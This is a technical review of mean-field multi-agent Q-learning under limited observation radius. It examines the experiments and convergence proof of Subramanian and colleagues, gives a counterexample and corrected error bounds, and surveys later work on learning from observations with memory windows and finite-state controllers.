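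The comparison includes independent Q-learning, mean-field Q-learning and a mean-field actor-critic, which trains a separate network for the policy. The mean-field methods average over only the visible agents. Each method first trained two teams against each other, for 3,000 episodes in Multibattle and 2,000 in the other games. Teams trained by different methods then played each other in 1,000 test games, swapping sides halfway in the two battle games. The team with more survivors won. Subramanian and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs.

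The table gives p-values for the fixed-radius learners' lead, usually over the next-best method. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and the paper treats values below 0.05 as significant. The last two columns compare the fixed-radius learners with versions of independent and mean-field Q-learning that have a recurrent layer, which gives them a memory of past observations.

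| Game | Reward at end of training | Test games | Training, recurrent rivals | Test games, recurrent rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multibattle | < 0.03 | < 0.01 | not given | < 0.01 |
| Battle-Gathering | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.04 | < 0.02 |
| Predator-Prey | < 0.1 | < 0.01 | < 0.06 | < 0.03 |

The fixed-radius learners won more than half of their test matches against each rival in Multibattle and had a clear lead in the other two games. In Multibattle they took the lead in training after about 1,800 episodes, but the difference was not significant at that point (p < 0.3). Their training lead in Predator-Prey was not significant even at the end. Their advantage over mean-field Q-learning was largest in Multibattle. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that partial information matters less in the other games, where agents can see the food or have distinct roles.

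The version designed for random visibility beat the fixed-radius version in Multibattle when visibility was random (p < 0.02). It also won its test games in all three settings, although its training lead in Predator-Prey was again not significant (p < 0.4).

In 1,000 games, winning 55% is enough to give p < 0.01 against a fair coin, so a small p-value does not mean a large advantage. The training rewards are also hard to compare because each method trained against itself. Multibattle has no penalty for dying, so a team can earn more just because its opponents defend badly. The test games avoid this problem because the methods play each other directly.

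The recurrent learners did badly in Multibattle, where they settled early on a poor strategy. In Battle-Gathering they learned to collect food but still lost. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that memory overloads agents that already receive a lot of information, but they do not test this.

### Varying the radius

Subramanian and colleagues also trained fixed-radius learners in Multibattle with radii of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units, with 20 runs each. Rewards rose with the radius but were almost the same at 8 and 10. The increases in reward from 2 to 4, from 4 to 6 and from 6 to 8 were not individually significant (p < 0.4, p < 0.2 and p < 0.2), but the increase from 2 to 10 was (p < 0.01). With a radius of 2, the agents' rewards fell later in training, possibly because the agents became more defensive.

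Both teams had the same radius in each run, so the experiment does not show how much a team would gain by seeing further than its opponents. Rewards were higher partly because agents that see further waste fewer attacks on empty cells. Both teams may also have killed more, which would raise rewards because each kill earns 200 and does not directly reduce the reward of the victim's team.

### Winning games and playing an equilibrium

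A team that beats several rivals may still be far from a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always shows rock beats opponents who mostly show scissors but loses every round to one who notices and plays paper. The test games measure strength against only a few opponents, none of which was trained to exploit the fixed-radius learners.

A direct test would measure how much one agent gains by switching to its best reply while the others keep their policies, as Guo and colleagues did in their auctions. Rawat reports such a test in a simulated mean-field game where agents see only part of the state. After training, a dynamic program computes the best reply to the population's behaviour, and the gain from switching to it is the policy's approximate exploitability. The policy with memory was less exploitable by this measure than the one without, apparently because past observations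 help an agent infer population-wide random shocks. In the battle games, by contrast, the recurrent learners did poorly, although the games and learning methods differ.

The dynamic program is possible because a formula describes how the population evolves in that simulation. Multibattle has no such formula, so a researcher would have to freeze 49 trained agents and train the last one with a separate network. Any gain this agent made would be only a lower limit on the possible gain, since it might have failed to learn a better reply.

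Battles remain a common test for methods of this kind. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), for example, uses a MAgent battle in which each agent sees a window of 13 by 13 cells, or six cells in each direction.

### The Ising test

Only one experiment in the paper measured how far the learned Q-values were from the Nash Q-values, using mean squared error. It used the Ising game, which has the same choices and rewards as the earlier three-by-three example, with 100 agents and a temperature of 0.8. Each agent drew 10,000 samples from its belief at every step. Subramanian and colleagues used a table instead of a neural network.

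The researchers' theorem allows an error of up to 2D, where D is a constant. In training, the error fell steadily, and its 95% confidence interval eventually stayed below D/10. The researchers take this as a sign that a stronger theorem may be possible.

The comparison is loose because it sets a squared error against a bound on the error. D must be at least as large as the biggest difference between the values of an agent's two actions. In this game that difference is 4, since when all four neighbours choose up, choosing up earns 2 and choosing down earns −2. If D is 4, a mean squared error of D/10 corresponds to a typical error of 0.63, about a sixth of D. The theorem's limit of 2D would be 8, but even an untrained table of zeros is never wrong by more than 2.

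The Ising game is also an easy case for learners with limited sight. An agent's reward depends only on its four neighbours, so an agent that sees them misses nothing that affects its reward. The game also has no later states, so errors in estimated future values cannot build up.

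## The convergence proof for a fixed observation radius, step by step

According to the main theorem of Subramanian and colleagues, the Q-values of fixed-radius learners end within 2D of the Nash Q-values, where D is a constant. The proof has several gaps, and the theorem is false even for agents that see everyone. A corrected version still bounds the error and shows how it grows when agents see fewer other agents.

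### Seven assumptions and four theorems

The proof adapts the squeeze proof of Tsitsiklis, which encloses a Q-table between two bounds that close in on the fixed point of the update map F. It uses seven assumptions:

1. The learner eventually discards any given old value.
2. The noise in each update has mean zero given the past, and its variance grows at most with the square of the largest entry so far.
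3. Every learning rate is at least 0 and below 1.
4. F is monotone and continuous, and raising every entry by p raises no output by more than p. In the limit, F stays between x* − D and x* + D, where x* is some point.
5. The agents visit every table entry infinitely often, and rewards are bounded.
6. The policies are GLIE (greedy in the limit with infinite exploration).
7. In every stage game, the Nash equilibrium is a global optimum or a saddle point.

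In the theorems, n is the number of samples that an agent draws from its belief at each step, L is the number of actions, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. The constants M and K limit how fast a Q-value can change with the mean action and with the agent's own action.

- Theorem 1: under the first four assumptions, any process that does not diverge ends within 2D of x*.
- Theorem 2: each component of the estimated mean action ends within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true one, with probability at least δ.
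- Theorem 3: the Q-values of fixed-radius learners and mean-field learners then differ by at most Z = M L ln(2/δ)/(2n), with probability at least δ^(L−1).
- Theorem 4: the Q-values of fixed-radius learners end within 2D of the Nash Q-values, where D = Z + K√2, with the same probability.

Subramanian and colleagues list only assumptions 3, 5 and 7 in Theorem 4 and try to derive the others in its proof. They call the three listed assumptions minor, although they report that Hu and Wellman consider the stage-game condition strong.

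Subramanian and colleagues posted the paper on 31 December 2020 and revised it twice in January 2021. The final revision corrects typos and makes small changes in wording, but the assumptions, theorems and proofs are otherwise the same, and all the gaps described below remain. The version in the AAMAS conference proceedings has the same theorems but only proof sketches.

### From a fixed point to a band

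Tsitsiklis assumes that F has exactly one fixed point. Fixed-radius learners have lasting errors in their targets, so Subramanian and colleagues replace the fixed point with a band of width D on either side of x*. Their upper bounds follow the rule

Aᵏ⁺¹ = ½ (Aᵏ + F(Aᵏ) + D).

If these bounds converge to a limit A, then A = F(A) + D. Since F is at most x* + D, A is at most x* + 2D. The same argument applies to the lower bounds.

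The band condition is ambiguous. One reading is that, from some time on, F stays in the band for every table the learner reaches. Each entry is then an average of its old value, targets between x* − D and x* + D, and noise. The weight of the old value and the effect of the noise both fade, so the entry ends up within D of x*. For example, if x* = 10 and D = 1, no target exceeds 11. An entry that starts at 50 and moves halfway to a target of 11 each step goes to 30.5, 20.75 and 15.9, and approaches 11. This argument uses neither monotonicity nor continuity, and its error bound is half the size of the one in Theorem 1. But on this reading the assumption already contains most of the conclusion, since it places the targets near x*.

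The condition could also mean only that F(x*) is within D of x*. Then F(x) = x + D satisfies all the conditions on the map, but every update raises the entry, so it grows without limit. Theorem 1 excludes this example by assuming that the process doesn't diverge. It does not exclude F(x) = min(x + 1, 100), with x* = 0 and D = 1. This map is monotone and continuous, raising x by p raises the output by at most p, and F(0) = 1 is within D of x*. Its only fixed point is 100, so an entry that starts at 0 climbs to 100, although Theorem 1 allows it to end no higher than 2.

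The printed proof makes two mistakes here. The first is to assume that if Aᵏ is below some large bound, then Aᵏ + D is approximately below it too, and to repeat this approximation for every k. In the example, A rises by 1 at each step until it nears the cap, so the small amounts add up. The second is to subtract one inequality from another to show that the steps of A shrink. This is invalid, since subtracting 1 ≤ 5 from 4 ≤ 5 would give 3 ≤ 0.

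### Checking the conditions for Q-learning

To apply Theorem 1, Subramanian and colleagues must show that the update map of a fixed-radius learner meets the theorem's conditions. They check monotonicity for a fixed policy, where the value of the next state is an average with fixed weights. But the learner's policy depends on its Q-table, and raising a poor action's entry can lower the Boltzmann average. This problem disappears in the greedy limit, where the average becomes the maximum, which is monotone. The proof of Theorem 4 therefore relies on the limiting policies being greedy, which is not among the theorem's listed assumptions.

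The learning-rate assumption omits two conditions that stochastic approximation relies on, namely that the learning rates have an infinite sum and that their squares have a finite sum. A learning rate of 0 at every step satisfies the printed assumption, but the table then never changes. The proof still uses the first condition when it takes the product of all the factors 1 − α to be 0. The proof also includes the claim that the noise can be redefined so that it tends to 0. The noise assumption does not allow this, because a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability is just as noisy on the millionth try as on the first. The effect of the noise fades because the learner averages it using shrinking learning rates that meet the second condition. Restoring the original conditions of Tsitsiklis repairs both steps.

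The claim that F stays within D of the Nash Q-values has a more serious problem. The proof splits each target into the equilibrium payoff of the current stage game, the difference between fixed-radius and mean-field values, and the difference between mean-field and Nash values. It then treats the current stage game as if it had the true Nash payoffs, which is correct only if the table has already converged. If the table is off by 5 and γ = 0.95, this part of the target can be off by 4.75, even under Hu and Wellman's condition. The proof drops the difference between mean-field and Nash values by citing the theorem of Yang and colleagues, which fails in matching pennies.

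Infinite exploration also requires the agent to round its estimated mean actions to a finite grid. Otherwise it almost never draws the same value twice, and no table entry gets more than one update.

Even with rounding, the usual GLIE schedules may explore too little. Suppose two agents each explore with probability 1/t at step t. The chance that both explore is 1/t², which sums to only about 1.6 over an infinite run, so an entry that requires both to explore at once gets finitely many visits. A rate of 1/√t is slow enough for two agents. If an entry requires fifty agents to explore together, the rate must fall no faster than t^(−1/50), which is still 0.76 after a million steps.

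### The sampling error

Theorem 2 uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to fall from its expected value. For n draws between 0 and 1, the average is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of its expected value with probability at least 1 − δ, but the theorem gives the probability as δ. With 10,000 draws, this distance is 0.014 for δ = 0.05 and 0.006 for δ = 0.95, so the theorem as printed gives a higher probability for the tighter limit. The Ising test of Subramanian and colleagues uses δ = 0.95, for which Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a probability of only 5%.

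Theorem 3 raises the wrong probability to the power L − 1. With five actions and δ = 0.05, the printed guarantee holds with probability 0.05⁴, or about 1 in 160,000. The correct calculation adds the five components' probabilities of exceeding the limit. The total is at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so all five are within the limit with probability at least 75%.

These probabilities also apply to each step separately. The agent draws new samples at every step, so a miss with a 5% chance keeps recurring, and no limit of this kind holds at all late steps. An agent can avoid this by redrawing its samples whenever the estimate falls too far from the mean of its belief.

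The proof of Theorem 3 then mistakenly squares the distance from Theorem 2. If each of L components is off by at most u, the length of the error vector is at most u√L, but the proof uses Lu², which bounds the squared length. For five actions, 100 draws and δ = 0.05, the printed bound on the difference in Q-values is 0.09M and the correct one is 0.30M. With 10,000 draws, the printed bound is 0.0009M and the correct one is 0.03M, about 33 times larger. The correct bound shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

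Even with the square corrected, the proof does not bound the difference between the two learners. M limits how much one Q-function changes when the mean action changes, but Theorem 3 compares two learners' Q-functions. If one learner's entries were all 5 higher than the other's, both Q-functions would change equally fast with the mean action, so M would not limit that difference. Such differences can build up over time, because each learner updates toward its own estimates of later values.

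The sampling theorem also has little to do with limited sight. Its proof assumes that all agents are visible and that there are very many of them, so that the mean of the agent's belief is close to the true mean action. Here n is the number of draws from the belief, not the number of neighbours the agent sees. Theorem 2 therefore shows only how well an agent can recover its own belief by sampling from it.

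### The constant in D

The term K√2 in D does not shrink with more samples. The best actions of a fixed-radius learner and a mean-field learner may differ, so the proof adds the largest possible difference between the values of any two actions. This term is unnecessary, and D can be Z alone. If two tables differ by at most Z in every entry, their maxima also differ by at most Z, because the best action in one table is worth at most Z less in the other.

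With K√2 included, the bound is too loose to identify the best action. If, as the proof assumes, the mean-field Q-values equal the Nash Q-values, then no two actions differ by more than D in true value, but each entry may be wrong by up to 2D. Two such errors can reverse any difference below 4D, so every ranking of the actions is consistent with the theorem. In Multibattle, if one action kills an opponent and every other action lets it escape, the values differ by about 200, and the theorem allows an error of at least 400 in each.

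The theorem does not show that the learners' policies stay close to the equilibrium or eventually stop changing, though Subramanian and colleagues conclude both. Their proof allows the Q-values to oscillate within the band forever, and a greedy policy changes whenever a different action's Q-value becomes the largest.

### A counterexample with full sight

The following game satisfies the theorem's stage-game condition, and every agent sees all the others. At each step, each of 1,000 agents chooses A or B. An agent that chooses A earns 10 times the share of the others who choose A, and an agent that chooses B earns 5 times the share of the others who choose B. With γ = 0.95, the equilibrium in which everyone always chooses A is worth 10/0.05 = 200 to each agent. This is the highest possible value, so the equilibrium is a global optimum.

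Suppose the agents draw enough samples to estimate the mean action almost exactly. The update uses the current mean action to evaluate the next step, so the learner treats the others as if they will repeat their last actions. When everyone else chooses B, the learned value of choosing B is 5/0.05 = 100. The Nash Q-value is 5 + 0.95 × 200 = 195, because it is computed as if everyone switches to A from the next step on.

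The learned value is off by 95, but Theorem 4 allows an error of only 2D, which is about 20 here because the values of an agent's two actions differ by at most 10 for any mean action and Z is close to 0 with many samples. The largest error, about 127, occurs when a third of the others choose A. Even with ordinary step sizes and infinite exploration, the entries converge to exactly these values.

Everyone choosing B forever is also an equilibrium, but its Nash Q-values do not match the learned table either. Both have 100 for choosing B when everyone else chooses B. For choosing A when everyone else chooses A, the Nash Q-value is 10 + 0.95 × 100 = 105, while the learned value is 200.

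### What the learners do converge to

The example suggests a correct theorem. The target for an entry with mean action c uses only entries with the same c, so the Q-table splits into separate tables, one for each mean action on the grid. Suppose the agent sees the global state and estimates the mean action exactly, and the other agents affect rewards and next states only through this mean action. Then the updates to each table are ordinary Q-learning for a one-agent problem in which the others' mean action is always c.

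Each table converges with probability 1 to the optimal values of its one-agent problem if the agent updates every entry infinitely often, rewards are bounded and the step sizes meet the usual conditions. Convergence also requires that the policy become greedy or that the update use the maximum directly. The proof needs no condition on stage games because the targets do not involve an equilibrium. It still holds if other agents keep changing their policies, since the table already records their mean action.

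To compare the learned values with an equilibrium, choose one equilibrium of the game. Let V*(s) be its value in state s and Q*(s, a, c) its Nash Q-value when the others' mean action is c. Then let ε be the largest difference, over all states s and mean actions c, between

max_a Q*(s, a, c) and V*(s).

This is the error from expecting the others to repeat their last mean action instead of following the equilibrium. The target's error has two parts: γ times the table's current error and at most γε from this expectation. The approximate-contraction argument for a single learner then gives

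limiting error ≤ γε / (1 − γ).

In the game with a thousand agents, ε is about 6.67, so the bound is 0.95 × 6.67 / 0.05, or about 127. This equals the largest actual error, so the bound cannot be tighter in general. The error is 0 for the entries where everyone else chooses A, because in equilibrium the others then choose A again.

A policy that never becomes greedy adds to ε. With L actions and inverse temperature β, the Boltzmann average is below the maximum by at most ln(L)/β. For 21 actions and β = 10, this bound is 0.30, which can add up to 5.8 to the limiting error when γ = 0.95.

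### Putting the radius back

An agent with a radius misses some of the others' actions. Suppose there are N other agents and it sees m of them. The true share of agents that take an action is

(m/N) × (share among visible agents) + ((N − m)/N) × (share among unseen agents).

The visible share can therefore be wrong by up to (N − m)/N. An agent in Multibattle sees about 7 of the other 49, so the error can be as large as 42/49, or 0.86. This happens, for example, when all seven visible agents attack and none of the others do, which makes the visible share 1 and the true share 0.14.

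Drawing more samples does not reduce this error, because every draw comes from a belief that contains no information about the unseen agents. With 10,000 draws instead of 100, the agent would estimate the mean of its belief ten times more precisely, but the mean would be just as wrong. If the visible agents were a random sample and half of all agents attacked, the typical error would be about 0.18, but it can be larger because the visible agents are the nearest ones.

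The error affects learning because the agent records each reward under the wrong mean action. Suppose an agent's reward equals the share of the others that attack. In the example above it earns 0.14, but records this under "everyone attacks", for which the correct reward is 1. Let d be the largest share of the other agents whose actions the estimate gets wrong, and let C limit how fast Nash Q-values change with that share, so that misjudging a share d changes them by at most Cd. Each target can then be off by a further Cd, and the corrected bound becomes

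limiting error ≤ (Cd + γε) / (1 − γ).

The term Cd has no factor γ because the error affects the current reward as well as the next state's value. The bound requires every estimate from some time on to be wrong about at most a share d, so the agent has to redraw outlying samples. The bound also still assumes that the agent's table is indexed by the global state. A table indexed by observations adds another error, because each entry averages over states that look alike.

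The table shows what contributes to d with Multibattle's 49 other agents (seven of them visible), 21 actions and 100 draws. It assumes a prior count of 1 for each action and no counts carried over from earlier steps.

| Source of error | Share misjudged | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the belief | About 0.04 or less on average | More draws |
| Prior counts | Up to 0.71 | Smaller prior counts, or more visible agents |
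| Unseen agents | Up to 0.86 | A larger radius |

These errors can add up or partly cancel, but d is never more than 1. Rounding the estimate to a grid adds a little more error. The prior would matter even with full sight, since 21 prior counts against 49 observed actions can shift the estimate by 0.29.

With C = 1, ε = 0 and γ = 0.95, the unseen agents alone contribute 0.86/0.05, or about 17, to the bound on the limiting error. To guarantee an error below 1, d must be below 0.05, so an agent would have to see at least 47 of the other 49. The bound assumes the worst case, in which the unseen agents behave as differently as possible and affect rewards as much as nearby agents do. If distant agents barely affect an agent's rewards, the mean action over all 49 is the wrong quantity to estimate, and the error may be much smaller.

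### Why unseen actions are not delayed information

The assumption about vanishing information delay applies to old entries of the learner's own Q-table, not to delays in learning what distant agents are doing. The proof of Theorem 4 sets the Q-table delays to zero, so each update reads the current table.

A learner never observes an action taken outside its radius, however long it waits. Suppose the radius is 6 and an agent ten cells away lifts a crate at step 100. If the two agents meet at step 110, the learner sees only what the other agent does at step 110. The reward from step 100 stays recorded under the wrong mean action, and later updates repeat this kind of mistake whenever the visible agents behave differently from the rest.

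If agents could communicate, they could learn about events outside their radius after a delay. If agents with a radius of 6 passed on what they saw once per step, news from an agent 18 cells away could arrive after about three steps, provided other agents stood in between. The learner could then wait for the news before updating the entry for the earlier step. The fixed-radius algorithm does not use such messages.

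### How later work uses the theorem

*Partially Observable Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on Graph-Attention* uses the 2D bound and bases its own analysis on the same steps. Its learning-rate assumption also requires only that the rates lie between 0 and 1, and its bound on the mean action again holds with probability "at least δ". This bound uses the number of neighbours the agent observes instead of the number of draws.

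This change makes the bound depend on what an agent can see, unlike the original. But Hoeffding's inequality then requires the observed neighbours to behave like independent random draws from the whole population. The method selects neighbours for their importance, so they are not a random sample. Even with a random sample, seven neighbours would limit the error in each component only to 0.51 at 95% confidence. The analysis avoids this problem by assuming that every agent is globally observable and that the average over the selected neighbours is close to the true mean action.

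## Learning from observations instead of states

Fixed-radius learners do not see the global state, so each Q-table entry averages over all the global states that look the same within the radius.

### What the table converges to

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in 1994 that Q-learning still converges when a lone agent treats its latest observation as the state. The agent must follow a fixed exploring policy, and the hidden state must settle into stable long-run frequencies under that policy. They did not work out what the limit means, as Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs and Near Optimality*, point out. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a one-agent problem with a hidden state.)

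The limit solves a Bellman equation with averaged rewards and transitions:

Q\*(o, a) = r\*(o, a) + γ Σₒ′ P\*(o′ | o, a) max_b Q\*(o′, b).

Here r\*(o, a) is the agent's average reward for taking action a at observation o, and P\*(o′ | o, a) is how often observation o′ comes next. If the policy uses only the current observation, both averages weight each hidden state by its share of the visits to o. These shares depend on the exploring policy, so different exploring policies can produce different tables. If the agent sees the full state, there are no hidden states to average over, so every exploring policy leads to the same table.

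Tsitsiklis's single-learner proof does not cover this case because it requires the noise in each update to average zero given the whole history. This can fail when states are hidden, since the last few observations can reveal which hidden state the agent is in. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove convergence under a weaker condition. For every observation and action, the average reward and the frequencies of the next observation must converge, and the step size on the n-th visit must be about 1/n.

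The proof first fixes the next-state values at their limits. The remaining noise in a Q-table entry is then a running average, which goes to zero by assumption. The error from using the current values instead of the limits shrinks by a factor of about γ in each round, as in the contraction proof for a single learner.

Step sizes matter more here than in ordinary Q-learning. Suppose the hidden state alternates between one where an action gives a reward of 1 and one where it gives 0. Step sizes of 1/n weight all visits equally, so with γ = 0 the action's Q-value converges to 0.5. Step sizes that are 0 on every second visit and shrink suitably on the others also have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, but the agent then learns from only one of the two states, and the Q-value converges to 1 or 0.

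Q-learning can also converge when the agent uses more than its latest observation. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* proves a similar result for an agent that compresses its history into finitely many internal states, again under a fixed randomized policy. *Adaptive Agent Design* (2026) proves convergence for soft Q-learning, which smooths the maximum in the update, when the rule for updating the internal state has arbitrary memory. The usefulness of the limit depends on what the internal state leaves out.

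### A rival just outside the radius

Suppose an agent sees nobody, but a rival may be standing just outside its radius. The agent can either gather food, for a reward of 1 if the rival is absent and 0 if it is present, or stand guard, for a reward of 0.4 regardless. Guarding deters the rival, which is absent at the next step with probability 0.6 after guarding and 0.2 after gathering. The agent observes the same thing in every case.

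If the agent guards on a random share p of its steps, the rival is absent on a share 0.2 + 0.4p of all steps, and the average reward for gathering is also 0.2 + 0.4p. The discount factor does not affect the comparison, because both actions lead to the same observation, which adds the same amount to both Q-values.

| Agent's policy | Rival absent | Gathering pays | Guarding pays | Better entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
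| Gather almost always | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | Guard |
| Guard almost always | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Gather |
| Each half the time | 40% | 0.4 | 0.4 | Tie |

An agent that nearly always gathers learns that guarding is better, and an agent that nearly always guards learns that gathering is better. The even mixture is the only policy consistent with the values learned from its own data. A GLIE policy, which explores forever but becomes greedy in the limit, cannot converge to it. The same conflict arose in matching pennies, where both agents were learning. Here the rival follows a fixed rule, so the conflict comes from the agent's limited sight alone.

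With ε-greedy exploration, the entry for gathering rises while the agent mostly guards and falls while it mostly gathers. The entry therefore approaches 0.4 (if γ = 0), and the greedy action keeps switching forever. The entry rises slowly because the agent rarely tries gathering while it mostly guards. Once the agent switches to gathering, it updates the entry at almost every step, so the entry soon falls again. As a result, the agent gathers on only about a tenth of its steps when ε = 0.1.

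A Boltzmann policy with a constant temperature has a fixed point, which in this example is the even mixture at every temperature. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a 2002 proof by Perkins and Pendrith that such fixed points exist when the policy changes continuously with the Q-table. It adds that the policy at the fixed point can earn much less reward than one that keeps switching.

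The rival example has this property. The even mixture earns 0.4 per step. Guarding on a random three quarters of steps earns 0.425, but the learner doesn't find this policy because the values in its table don't reflect that guarding keeps the rival away. Alternating between the two actions earns 0.5, because the agent then always gathers right after guarding.

### Adding memory

To alternate, the agent has to remember its last action. If its table has separate entries for "guarded last" and "gathered last", the entries no longer depend on how the agent explores, because the chance that the rival is absent depends only on the last action. The greedy policy then alternates between guarding and gathering, and a GLIE learner converges to it.

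Kara and Yüksel (2021) extend this idea to a window containing the last N + 1 observations and the last N actions. Under a fixed exploring policy, the table converges to the optimal values of an approximate problem. In that problem, the agent starts every window with the same belief about the hidden state, given by the state's long-run frequencies under the exploring policy. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule, using only what is in the window. The true belief also depends on everything before the window, so the approximation is good if that earlier history no longer matters much.

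A filter is the rule that updates the belief. Filter stability means that two observers with different initial beliefs end up with nearly the same belief after the same observations and actions, so the initial belief stops mattering. In the rival example this takes one step, because the last action determines the chance that the rival is absent, whatever the agent believed before. The filter is not stable if a rival hides behind one of two walls and stays there for good. An agent that saw the rival hide 20 steps ago still knows where it is if the agent remembers the whole history, but not if the agent remembers only the last 10 steps.

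Kara and Yüksel bound the cost of forgetting. If α < 1, and some conditions on exploration hold, the window policy's expected loss compared with the best policy that uses the whole history is at most

4C αᴺ / (1 − γ)², where α = (1 − δ_T)(2 − δ_O).

C is the largest one-step cost. The overlap between two distributions is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6) overlap by 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. δ_T is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two states when the agent takes the same action in both. δ_O is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states.

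One of their examples is a machine that is either working or broken, with a sensor that is right 70% of the time. The overlaps are δ_T = 0.5 and δ_O = 0.6, so α is 0.7. With γ = 0.8 and a largest cost of 4, the bound on the loss is 400 × 0.7ᴺ. No policy can lose more than 20, so the bound is uninformative until N reaches 9, and it falls below 1 only at N = 17. A table for N = 17 has about 69 billion entries, although the machine has only two states, two observations and two actions. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the window length.

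Short windows can work better than the bound implies. In two other versions of the example, α is above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee, but the loss still fell as the window grew from zero to two steps. The 2024 paper has a related example in which the agent sees whether a machine works but not whether it has a lasting fault, which makes repairs fail until it clears. An agent that sees only the current condition learns to repair a broken machine at once, for an expected discounted cost of about 1.66. If it also remembers the previous condition, it learns to repair only a machine that has been broken for two steps, and the cost falls to about 1.59. Waiting helps because a machine that has just broken has the fault with probability 0.6, and the fault may clear during the wait.

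A fixed radius rarely meets the condition α < 1. Without sensor noise, two states that look different to the agent share no observations, so δ_O is 0 and α is 2(1 − δ_T). The condition then requires δ_T above 0.5. On the grid with crates, two agents in opposite corners cannot reach the same cell in one step, so δ_T is 0 and α is 2. The condition is only sufficient, so memory may still help on the grid, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

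The formula also gives a smaller loss for poorer sensors, since α falls as the observations of different states become more alike. A small loss therefore means only that the window is nearly as good as the whole history of observations, and both may be much worse than seeing the state.

An agent can track its full belief and round it to a finite set instead of using the window. According to the 2024 paper, this requires a weaker form of filter stability but, unlike Q-learning, also requires a model of the environment.

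### Windows in games

The window results apply to a game as long as the other agents keep their policies fixed. If the others are also learning, a proof must also account for their changing behaviour.

Jordan and Kamgarpour study learning from observations instead of states in potential games with a fixed number of steps H, in which players cannot affect one another's states. Players do not communicate. Each sees only its own actions, rewards and noisy observations of its own state, and chooses actions based on its last m observations and the actions between them.

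The method repeats three steps:

1. Every player keeps its policy fixed, apart from some random exploration, for many episodes. It counts how often each window follows another and averages its rewards.
2. It uses these estimates to calculate Q-values backwards from the last step of the game.
3. It moves its policy a small step toward the action with the highest Q-value. Small steps avoid the cycles that simultaneous best replies can cause.

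This method seeks an approximate local-sight equilibrium and is not Q-learning. With high probability, at least one of the joint policies it produces during learning is an ε-Nash equilibrium, even when a player can switch to a policy that remembers its whole history. The theorem does not guarantee that the last policy is one.

If each new observation shrinks the difference between two beliefs by at least a factor of 1 − ρ, using windows of length m instead of the whole history changes a player's value by at most 4H²(1 − ρ)^(m−1). An exact equilibrium of the simplified game, in which players know only their windows, is then an approximate equilibrium of the real game, with an error at most twice as large. For H = 100 and ρ = 0.5, a window of length 18 keeps the equilibrium error below 1, out of a largest possible total reward of 100.

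The required window grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the target error, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the window. The total number of samples is therefore quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any fixed power of 1/ε but more slowly than an exponential. It does not grow exponentially with the number of players. The constants are large, however. With two actions, a window of 3, a target error of 0.1 and every observation having probability at least 0.45 in every state, one factor in the required number of episodes per round is already about 8 billion.

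The theorem also requires that every observation be possible in every state and that the learning policies often visit the windows a best reply would visit. The players could meet the first condition by adding noise to their own observations. Jordan and Kamgarpour regard the second as a limitation and leave open which games meet it.

Their experiments needed much less data. In one, two users share a radio channel for six steps. Each user has a queue that may hold a packet and a sensor that reports the queue correctly only 55% of the time. A user earns a reward for transmitting a packet, but both users lose if they transmit at the same time. With 100,000 episodes per round, the most that either user could gain by deviating fell by one to two orders of magnitude within about 20 rounds, and longer windows reduced it further. Jordan and Kamgarpour calculated this gain exactly and allowed deviations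 that use the whole history, so the experiment directly tests how close the users are to equilibrium. Their theory explains little of the result, since ρ is only about 0.004 in this game and the window bound exceeds the largest possible total reward.

In the other experiment, two agents move on a three-by-three grid with a narrow passage, and both lose reward when they share a cell. Each sees its own cell correctly a little more than half the time. Their combined return stayed near −19 with a window of 1, but reached about 5.15 with a window of 2 and 5.32 with a window of 3. The theorem does not cover this case, because agents that reach the goal stay there forever and filter stability fails, but longer memory still helped. The researchers could not calculate best replies because each player has about 2.8 quadrillion possible histories, so the result does not show that the agents were near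 an equilibrium.

In neither experiment do agents observe their neighbours, as agents with a radius would.

### Finite-state controllers

A window always stores the most recent steps, even if an older step was more important. A finite-state controller instead has a fixed number of memory states and a rule for moving between them after each action and observation. In the rival example, two memory states are enough, one for each possible last action.

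Yang and Doan (2026), in *Internal State-Based Policy Gradient Methods for Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, study agents that use such controllers in potential games. The agents broadcast part of what they observe to a shared memory, which each agent compresses into a finite number of states. Each agent also has its own finite memory. The designer sets the memory rules in advance, and the agents learn only which actions to take. They learn by natural policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that do better than the policy's average, so this is not Q-learning either.

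Let T be the number of updates. Averaged over them, the most that any agent could gain by deviating is at most

(a term that shrinks like 1/√T) + (a term that depends on the controller).

The first term also appears in potential games where agents see the full state. The second does not shrink with more training. It depends on d, the largest distance between the beliefs based on all the shared information and on its compressed version. If the compressed memory loses nothing relevant, d is 0 and the second term disappears.

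For small d, the controller term grows like √d, so halving it requires a memory four times as accurate. The term's constants are also large. With two agents, γ = 0.95, a potential between −1 and 1 at each step and the most favourable values of the other constants, d = 0.01 gives a controller term of about 62. If the agents share a reward equal to the potential, no agent can gain more than 40 by deviating, so the bound guarantees nothing.

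The target is an equilibrium among finite-state controllers, which is a restricted kind of local-sight equilibrium with communication. The theorem also assumes that each agent knows exactly how much better each action is than its current average, so it does not cover estimation from samples. In simulations with neural networks and a related learning method, agents with finite-state controllers consistently did better than agents that used only their current observation. In one of the three test games, two agents look for food on a four-by-four grid and see only to a distance of 1. The tests used shared rewards and did not measure how much an agent could gain by deviating.

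### Q-learners that stop at a subjective equilibrium

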